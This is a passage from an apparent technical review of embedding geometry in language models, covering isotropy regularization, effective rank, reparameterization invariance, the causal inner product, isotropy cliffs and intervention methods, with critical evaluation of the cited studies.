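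Mickus and Attieh use their argument to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Isotropy tended to help with tasks that require graded rankings, such as word similarity, retrieval and comparisons between languages, where clusters would cause sudden jumps in similarity. But the type of task can't be the whole explanation. Rajaee and Pilehvar, whom they cite, fine-tuned models on sentence similarity, which is also a graded task, and found that enforcing isotropy lowered performance. It seems to matter, too, whether the model has been trained for the task.

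### Calibrating models during fine-tuning

Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tested three ways of increasing isotropy on tasks for which they fine-tuned the models:

- Cosine regularization is the penalty that Gao and colleagues introduced for the average cosine of the output embeddings.
- Spectrum control penalizes the output matrix when its singular values decay too quickly. With σ_k as the k-th largest singular value, the polynomial version adds a multiple of Σ_k (σ_k − c₁k^γ)² to the loss. The constants c₁ and γ set a target curve that falls slowly, which spreads the variance over more directions. There is also an exponential version.
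- The flow method uses the invertible map from BERT-flow to make the hidden vectors Gaussian.

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They ran each experiment three times and tried the flow method, which takes a lot of computation, only on BERT. The calibrated models usually scored about the same as or lower than the uncalibrated ones. Only two improvements were statistically significant.

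Even those two improvements may be due to chance. The results contain about 100 comparisons between a calibrated and an uncalibrated model, so a 5% significance threshold would produce two or three false improvements on average if calibration had no effect. One of the two was a rise of 0.45 points for RoBERTa on one version of MNLI. The other was on WNLI, where calibrated RoBERTa scored 57.28%. That is less than one point above the 56.34% that several other calibrated models scored in all three runs, probably because they always gave the same answer.

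Ding and colleagues used M-BART for translation and BART for summarization. Both models read a text and generate another. The partition score in the table is for the polynomial version of spectrum control, and a score of 1 indicates isotropy. Translation is scored with BLEU and summarization with ROUGE-1, a similar measure of word overlap.

| Task | Uncalibrated | Cosine penalty | Spectrum control | Partition score before | Partition score after |
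|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian | 26.15 | 26.07 | 22.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| German to English | 22.81 | 23.03 | 16.27 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| News summaries | 38.21 | 38.21 | 37.36 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Ding and colleagues tested the flow method on smaller datasets, where it lowered all three scores slightly and left the partition score almost unchanged. It also took about ten times as long per epoch for translation. They conclude that more isotropy is associated with worse performance and advise against using calibration to improve task results.

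The practical advice is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that isotropy itself does harm. The cosine penalty and the flow hardly changed the partition score, so they didn't really test the effect of isotropy. Only spectrum control changed the score much, and it seems to have disrupted the models. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, every model with spectrum control predicted the same class for all inputs. A strong penalty can cause this failure by damaging weights the model relied on, whatever the final geometry.

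The partition scores also describe the output matrix, which has one row per possible output. In translation, the rows cover the whole vocabulary. By this definition, a two-way GLUE task has only two rows, and the spread of two vectors is little evidence about the hidden states, so the translation results are more relevant.

Ding and colleagues suggest that calibration fails because the vectors are already isotropic within clusters, as Cai and colleagues had argued. That explanation is doubtful, because almost any large cluster looks isotropic when measured by average cosine similarity once its mean is subtracted.

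### Moving isotropy in both directions

A better experiment would change isotropy by varying amounts, upwards and downwards, with the same method. This is the aim of I-STAR, a penalty that Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, add to the ordinary loss L_CE during fine-tuning:

L = L_CE + λ · (1 − IsoScore*)

Training can lower the loss by making the vectors more isotropic if λ is positive, or less isotropic if λ is negative. The penalty covers the token vectors of all layers together, so differences between the layers' mean vectors also affect it.

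IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore for small batches. A batch often has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, and such a sample can't show how the variance spreads over all directions. Rudman and Eickhoff demonstrate this with a 768-dimensional distribution whose true score is 0.86. For a sample of 700 points, the ordinary formula should give only about 0.44. They correct for this by mixing the covariance matrix of the batch, Σ_X, with a more reliable one, Σ_S:

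Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ) Σ_X + ζ Σ_S

They compute Σ_S from about 250,000 token vectors and update it after every epoch, and ζ sets its weight. The rest of the calculation follows IsoScore and is differentiable, so it can be used in training. Without this correction, performance could drop by up to about 6%.

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. They tried several positive and negative values of λ; negative values lower isotropy. The table shows how scores changed relative to ordinary fine-tuning, for negative values and for the cosine penalty, averaged over the nine tasks, all scored out of 100.

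| Model | Tasks improved by lowering isotropy | Average change, lower isotropy | Average change, cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 of 9 | +0.50 | −1.33 |
| BERT | 8 of 9 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| DistilBERT | 7 of 9 | +0.25 | −0.31 |

Across the values of λ, models with more isotropic representations tended to score lower. The trend was clearest on question answering, a small entailment task and STS-B, but was absent for ALBERT on two tasks. The cosine penalty changed the mean of the vectors, especially in one coordinate, but did not make them isotropic. After fine-tuning on film reviews with this penalty, the last layers had IsoScore* values of only 0.004 to 0.007.

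On STS-B, the effect of isotropy depends on how the vectors are used. Removing the top directions from unmodified BERT vectors made their cosines match human ratings much better. After fine-tuning on STS-B, BERT's correlation with those ratings reaches about 86, and pushing the model towards isotropy lowers it. This is because a model can learn during fine-tuning to use or ignore a dominant direction, while a plain cosine gives that direction full weight.

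Rudman and Eickhoff's results do not establish their conclusion that anisotropy is essential for good performance on tasks. Lowering isotropy improved scores by less than half a point on average, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. They also tuned two hyperparameters for I-STAR, λ and ζ, that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. Trying more settings and keeping the best can produce a small advantage by chance.

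Positive and negative values of λ also don't affect training equally. Suppose the isotropy score for all layers together starts as low as 0.007, like those of the last layers. With λ = −5, lowering isotropy further can then reduce the loss by at most 0.035. With λ = 5, making the vectors isotropic can reduce it by almost 5. The decline in performance at positive values may therefore reflect a drastic reorganization of a trained model in a few epochs, which Rudman and Eickhoff mention as a limitation.

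"Stable Anisotropic Regularization" gives two reasons why lower isotropy should help. One is that anisotropy helps training escape poor solutions, but this refers to anisotropy in the random variation of the training updates, not in the arrangement of token vectors. The other is that networks with lower intrinsic dimension in their later layers tend to perform better. I-STAR, the paper's regularization method, did lower intrinsic dimension along with isotropy, but because the two changed together, we can't tell from the experiment which one matters, if either does. The results do show that fine-tuned models don't need isotropic vectors to perform well, and that forcing isotropy on them during fine-tuning is usually a mistake.

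### Geometry across trained language models

None of these fine-tuning experiments shows whether a model that is more isotropic after pretraining is a better language model. A model doesn't need isotropic middle layers to be good. Qwen3-8B has a very high average cosine but is far more capable than GPT-2.

Coupled Adam tests this more directly for the embedding table. In the longest training run of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's largest model, it cut the mean-norm ratio by about two thirds but left the loss practically unchanged. The table's mean vector therefore seems to have little effect on how well a large model predicts text.

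Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, looked for a general relationship. They trained 108 small language models with a design like that of the open model OLMo. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, the learning rate and how far it falls by the end of training, and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Their main measure was the effective rank of the output embedding matrix. If σ_k are its singular values,

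p_k = σ_k / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

They divide the result by its highest possible value, so 100% means all singular values are equal. Because the formula doesn't square the singular values, one dominant direction affects it much less than it affects IsoScore. If one of 768 singular values is ten times as large as the others, the effective rank is still 98% of its maximum, while a centred cloud with the same singular values has an IsoScore of about 0.09.

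Models with a higher effective rank generally had lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among models with 4 million parameters and a loss around 6.5. The worst models were not those with the lowest rank. Loss on the original type of text predicted performance on text from other sources better than effective rank did.

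The way the models were trained explains much of the mismatch, since the same setting can raise effective rank and make predictions better, worse or neither:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | best value depends on model size |
| Higher final learning rate | rises | rises |
| More training text | rises | falls |

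The last row could explain part of the general link between high rank and low loss. But it doesn't isolate the amount of text, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and used larger batches for the longer texts, and larger batches raise effective rank on their own. They conclude that good training settings produce good models, with high effective rank as a by-product.

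Kulkarni and colleagues' best test of a causal claim concerns saturation, the late decline in performance of some small Pythia models. Earlier work attributed saturation to the low rank of the output matrix. In Pythia-14M, effective rank drops sharply just as the loss gets worse. When they trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of attention, neither change occurred. A version trained on less text with smaller batches had a much lower effective rank, but its loss didn't get worse. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause saturation, although a sudden drop might still contribute.

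Geometry did matter when the models were compressed by storing their weights with less precision. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, predicted text well despite an extremely low effective rank but became much worse after compression. A low effective rank can thus be a sign that a model will respond badly to a particular change, even if it is a poor guide to current performance.

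Other measures were no better at predicting performance. The partition score of the output matrix stayed near 0.5 for most models and was lower mainly in those with weak weight decay. The lower scores may partly reflect longer vectors, since the partition score depends on scale. The final hidden states had low average cosines and varied less between models than the output matrices did. Their geometry did not explain the differences in performance either.

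All 108 models are tiny by current standards, and the study doesn't cover the middle layers, where anisotropy is often greatest. For the models and layers it does cover, loss is a far better guide to a model's quality than any of these measures, and it is just as easy to compute.

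## What the geometry says about the model's computation

A transformer multiplies each token's hidden vector by weight matrices, and the results determine its predictions. It never computes the cosine between the hidden vectors of two tokens. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if the angles between hidden vectors in one model are very different from those in the other, which limits what we can infer about the computation from those angles.

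### The same predictions from different angles

Let h be the last hidden vector and W the output matrix, so that the scores of the vocabulary items are Wh. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹. Then

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

Every score stays the same for every input, but the cosines change. Suppose two contexts have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, and let

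A = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The vectors become (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), whose cosine is 1.8/1.81 = 0.994. If a vocabulary item has the row (2, 1) in W, its scores in the two contexts are 2 and 1. Its row in WA⁻¹ is about (5.79, −4.21), which gives the same scores with the new vectors.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude that training does not determine a natural inner product, because the training objective depends on the vectors only through the predicted probabilities. This extends an argument by Steck and colleagues, who rescaled individual coordinates of a recommender model.

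The same argument applies to anisotropy. If the mean vector has length 3 and the residuals have length 1, a matrix A that shrinks the vectors' components along the mean to a hundredth of their size lowers the average cosine from about 0.9 to about 0.001. A matrix that whitens the vectors raises their IsoScore to 1. The average cosine and IsoScore of the last hidden vectors therefore can't be determined from the model's predictions alone.

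In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such changes to two trained image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, while the cosines between hidden vectors shifted by 0.13 on average in a small network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a convolutional network for photographs. In the digits network, about 8.4 of ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Cain writes that roughly 28% changed, but this misreads the overlap score of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours two lists share divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. The experiments illustrate the algebra, and the size of the shifts depends on the chosen matrices.

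How much a measure can say about the model depends on which changes leave it alone. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measures in this way. Applied to the measures used for contextual embeddings, their scheme gives:

| Change to the vectors | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Number of independent directions, and what a linear classifier can read out |
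| Rotation and uniform rescaling | Also cosines, IsoScore, and intrinsic dimension estimated from neighbours |
| Rotation only | Also lengths and distances |

Outlier dimensions don't survive even a rotation, since they are defined by single coordinates.

### What restricts the choice of A

Inside a transformer, normalization prevents the next weights from undoing most choices of A. With the root-mean-square normalization used in many current models, those weights receive h/|h|, up to a constant factor. If h is replaced by Ah, they receive Ah/|Ah| instead, and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives h/|Ah|. This matches the original input, up to a constant factor, only if A changes the length of every vector by the same factor. The matrix in the example multiplies the length of (1, 1) by 1.9 and the length of (1, −1) by 0.1, so no fixed weight matrix can undo both changes.

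Rotations pass this test. One could rotate the whole residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, together with all the weights that read from it or write to it. This would first require moving the normalization's learned scales into the weights that follow. The rotation would preserve the cosines but spread an outlier dimension over many coordinates. Every layer must use the same rotation, because all layers add to the same sum. So the cosines in a transformer's middle layers are much less arbitrary than the simple argument suggests.

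The last hidden vector can change in more ways without affecting the model's predictions. Multiplying by any invertible matrix is the same as rotating, rescaling the coordinates and rotating again. In a model with this type of normalization and separate input and output tables, rotating the residual stream can provide the first rotation, and the scales of the final normalization can provide the rescaling. The second rotation doesn't affect cosines. Such a model could therefore make the same predictions with any of the cosines that an invertible A can produce. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, which rules out most of these changes.

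Training also favours some of the equivalent solutions over others. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and in the example, A raises the squared length of the item's row from 5 to about 51. Adam's steps depend on the coordinate system, which is why outliers disappeared when researchers rotated the coordinates. Bernas and colleagues found that, even without Adam, weight updates concentrate in the directions the activations already occupy.

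The geometry a model learns is therefore not arbitrary, but it can still reflect how the model was trained more than what it computes. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but argue that any more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. High average cosines meet this requirement fairly well because they recur in many families of models, but the positions of outlier dimensions don't meet it because they change with retraining.

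### Queries and keys

The geometry can vary much more freely inside an attention head, which uses queries and keys only through their inner products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every inner product q · k unchanged. Suppose the mean query is (1, 1) and the mean key is (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing that of every key by 10 gives means of (10, 1) and (0.1, 0), with a cosine of 0.995. Doing the reverse gives a cosine of 0.10, and the inner product of the means is 1 in all three cases.

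This weakens the evidence from Godey and colleagues, who found that the mean query and mean key in BERT's heads came to point in similar or opposite directions during training. Only the sign of the cosine between these means, not its size, is a property of the computation.

Many current models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that this restricts Λ to rotating and rescaling each pair, which is still enough to change the cosines. They apply the point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models that compute exactly the same function could discard different tokens. As an alternative, they propose a distance based on what the keys do:

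d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries q of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)²

This quantity is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same for every Λ. So geometry can describe the model's computation if we define distances in terms of that computation.

### An inner product from the output matrix

Park and colleagues take a similar approach to the output. Let e_y be the output vector of word y. The softmax gives

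log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (e_queen − e_king)

so the model's preference between the two words depends on how far h extends along the difference of their output vectors. If e_woman − e_man and similar pairs have about the same direction, that direction, u_gender, represents the concept. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

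Changing the gender of the next word without changing its language requires adding a vector v to h such that v · u_gender is positive and v · u_language is zero. Park and colleagues look for a symmetric positive definite matrix M such that the directions of separable concepts are orthogonal under the inner product aᵀMb. Then v = M u_gender meets both conditions, because v · u_gender = u_genderᵀ M u_gender > 0 and v · u_language = u_genderᵀ M u_language = 0.

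They can't find M by listing every concept, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary. For a word picked at random from it, knowing the value of one concept should reveal nothing about a separable one. If C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, this implies

v_genderᵀ C v_language = 0

With M = C⁻¹, the left-hand side becomes u_genderᵀ C⁻¹ u_language, so the assumption makes the two directions orthogonal. This choice is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then using ordinary inner products. Other solutions exist because the theory leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these numbers.

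Suppose a vocabulary contains only "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0.9), "roi" at (0.9, 1) and "reine" at (1.9, 1.9). The ordinary cosine between the gender direction (1, 0.9) and the language direction (0.9, 1) is 0.994, but with C⁻¹ it is 0. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix would not change this result, because C would change with them. The reparameterization argument therefore does not apply to the new inner product. But the new inner product depends on the vocabulary. Without "reine", the cosine would be 0.5, because the only French word left would be male.

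The same construction gives a useful way to compare hidden vectors. If two vectors differ by δ, δᵀCδ is the variance of the resulting score changes across the vocabulary. Like the softmax, it ignores any change in score that is the same for every vocabulary item. But it weights all items equally, including the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next.

Whitening the hidden vectors also gives cosines that don't depend on A, and these generally differ from the cosines based on C. Being unaffected by A is therefore not enough to make an inner product the right one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) experiments with both C and the ordinary inner product, while *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on Park and colleagues' version.

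### Tests and criticism of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalization and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference vectors of word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than those of random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They compared each pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs, so the result isn't circular.

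Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, except for related concepts such as the verb forms. The direction for French versus Spanish also separated the hidden vectors of French Wikipedia text from those of Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction did not.

They then added multiples of the gender vector v to the hidden vector for "Long live the". "Queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The preference for "King" over "king" stayed about the same, as it should if adding v changes only gender.

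The experiment does intervene on the model, but only at the last hidden vector. Only the output matrix and the softmax come after that vector, so one could calculate the outcome from the inner products of v with the output vectors. The experiment confirms that the output matrix has the required structure, but it can't show how earlier layers use gender. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers.

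Critics have mostly attacked the evidence from orthogonality. In LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so almost any two concepts should be nearly orthogonal. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the predicted geometry practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't occur. Yao and colleagues report that Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that whitening alone can induce near-orthogonality.

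The criticism also applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up from the same group that covers more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. It predicts, for example, that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". For comparison, one can replace "animal" with a random vector r. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the "mammal" vector is almost orthogonal to r, so subtracting r from it gives a vector that points away from r and is not orthogonal to it. This happens for any random r, whatever the model has learned about animals.

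Random directions would not produce the results for related concepts, for pairs left out of the estimate or for steering, so these results are better evidence. They support the view that some concepts have consistent directions in the output matrix, but they don't establish that C⁻¹ is the correct inner product for hidden vectors throughout the model.

### Isotropy cliffs

*Isotropy Cliffs* makes the more ambitious claim that a sudden fall in isotropy in the middle layers is a sign of the model making a decision. It studies five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on four multiple-choice tests. Each test appears in four prompt formats, each with zero, two or four worked examples, which makes 48 settings per model. Each question is represented by the hidden vector of the prompt's last token, just before the model names its answer.

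Averaged over the settings, IsoScore rises through the early layers, peaks at some layer L and drops at layer L+1. It is tiny throughout, at about 0.004 in the early layers and 0.012 at the peak. At the drop, the vectors begin to cluster by correct answer letter. On the science test ARC-Easy, decoding the answer directly from the intermediate vector was right 26% to 58% of the time at layer L and 68% to 96% at layer L+1. This is good evidence that the answer becomes readable around that layer. The clustering alone could explain the fall in isotropy.

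Settings with a larger drop in isotropy also had higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the change in isotropy and accuracy was between −0.78 and −0.92 for individual models, compared with almost zero overall for the change in intrinsic dimension.

Differences between the four tests could produce nearly all of this correlation. Qwen3-8B scores 32% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, 73% to 77% on Head-QA, 80% to 86% on OpenBookQA and 92% to 94% on ARC-Easy, so its accuracies don't overlap between tests. If the drops in isotropy had the same order but no relation to accuracy within any single test, the rank correlation would still be about −0.94, compared with the −0.90 observed for this model. A correlation within each test would be more informative.

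The results on MMLU-Pro, the hardest test, also count against treating a sharp drop in isotropy as a general sign of decision-making. Isotropy fell at the transition in only 3 of the 60 combinations of model and setting, yet Qwen3-8B chose the right answer about half the time, well above chance with seven options. A model can evidently decide on an answer without such a drop at the chosen layer.

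To test whether the top ten principal components of the vectors at one layer play a causal role, the researchers removed them and ran the rest of the model. They estimated the components on 4,000 OpenBookQA questions and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The last two columns show how much of the layer's variance the ten components account for.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Removed at L | Removed at L+1 | Variance at L | Variance at L+1 |
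|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 38% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% | 33% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% | 40% | 45% |

In four of the models, removing the components at layer L+1 lowers performance far more than removing those at layer L. The amount of variance removed doesn't explain the difference. Removing 57% of the variance at layer L lowers Qwen2.5-3B's score by less than two points, while removing 43% at layer L+1 lowers Llama-3.1-8B's by 26. The components at L+1 clearly contain something that these models' performance depends on.

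The removed components probably contain the answer. After the removal, decoding the answer directly from layer L+1 gave 26% to 30% accuracy in all five models, close to guessing. The removal therefore both raised isotropy and deleted the answer, and losing the answer is enough to explain the damage. Adding the components instead lowered isotropy but changed final accuracy at that layer by less than one point.

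Qwen3-8B's clusters also disappeared, but it lost only three points. The clusters formed again about five layers later, so the cliff at layer L+1 is not necessary for this model either. The experiment is evidence that the information in the top components plays a causal role, but not that isotropy itself does.

### When the top components leave out the language

High-variance directions don't always contain the information of interest. Holmström and colleagues found this when they compared four measures of how far multilingual models share representations across languages:

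- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values on sentences in one language with its values on the translations.
- The dominance score keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own.
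- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) checks how often a token's five nearest neighbours, by cosine in the full space, come from other languages.

They also fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks and tested it in other languages. The transfer score is the average accuracy in those languages.

| Model | Dominance score | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
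| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The multilingual XGLM has a dominance score similar to that of OPT, which learned mainly from English text, because of the projection. In every model with a high dominance score, two components held 98% of the variance at the layer with the highest score, so the method examined only a plane and ignored up to thousands of other directions.

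To see what the projection discards, Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers with high dominance scores, the classifiers performed at chance when given only the top components, but were right 96% to 99% of the time when given only the discarded remainder.

A component's variance doesn't show how well it separates groups. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability in both of two languages, while another is close to 1 in the first language and −1 in the second. The first coordinate holds 99.9999% of the variance but carries no information about the language, which the second identifies perfectly. Keeping only enough components to reach 98% of the variance discards the second coordinate, and the two languages then look completely mixed.

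Massive activations could produce such a plane in real models, since they dominate a layer's variance and occur on a few tokens regardless of language. Whatever the two components are, a high dominance score in these models shows only that the plane lacks language information, which the full representation can still contain.

Anisotropy affects the other measures differently. ANC subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so neither a long mean vector nor an outlier dimension can dominate it. ILO uses cosines, which a long mean vector can distort, but subtracting the mean changed ILO values by only 0.003 on average. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the direction shared by all vectors inflates CKA. This is doubtful because CKA, as usually defined, also subtracts the mean, though directions with very high variance could still dominate it.

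Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for the dominance score and 0.14 for CKA. ILO was the best predictor of the four and the only one that also predicted transfer significantly within model families. But the models come from only five families, and Holmström and colleagues stress that the correlations are not causal. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families with the best transfer, were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy seems to be a problem for some measures of sharing rather than for the models.

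### Intervening along a direction

A measure such as IsoScore summarizes all the directions in an embedding space in one number. Even a strong correlation between that number and accuracy doesn't show which directions the model uses, if any. Researchers can test whether the model uses a particular direction with an intervention, in which they change the vectors along that direction and record which predictions change.

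Adding a vector is an especially clean intervention, because its effect doesn't depend on the choice of A. If Ah replaces h, then Av replaces v, and

(WA⁻¹)(Ah + Av) = W(h + v)

Removing a direction is less straightforward because the usual method subtracts a vector's projection onto the direction, and projection depends on angles. In the original coordinates of the first example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). After multiplication by A, the same method removes the direction (1, 0.9) from (1.9, 1.9). Converted back to the original coordinates, the result is (−0.99, 1), so almost twice as much of the direction has been subtracted as before.

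Arditi and colleagues studied a model's refusal to answer requests, in work that Yao and colleagues discuss. They computed a single vector, the difference between two average activations, and used it in two interventions. In one, they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In the other, they projected its direction out of the activations, so only the direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims.

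The weights w of a linear classifier can be used to read a property from an embedding h, but they don't give the vector v to add to h to change that property. If we replace h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw while v becomes Av. Treating w and v as the same kind of direction therefore assumes a particular inner product.

A convincing intervention also needs controls. Making a change of the same size along random directions tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect, and checking predictions that should stay the same shows whether the change is specific. It helps to replace values with their averages as well as with zero, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations, because this distinguishes reliance on a constant from reliance on information about the text.

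To test isotropy cliffs, one could remove directions at layer L+1 that hold as much variance as the top ten components but do not separate the answers. If isotropy rose but accuracy did not fall, isotropy would not be the cause. One could also move a question's vector from the cluster for answer A to the cluster for answer B, leaving its other components unchanged. If the model then answered B, this would show that the direction between the clusters affects the decision.
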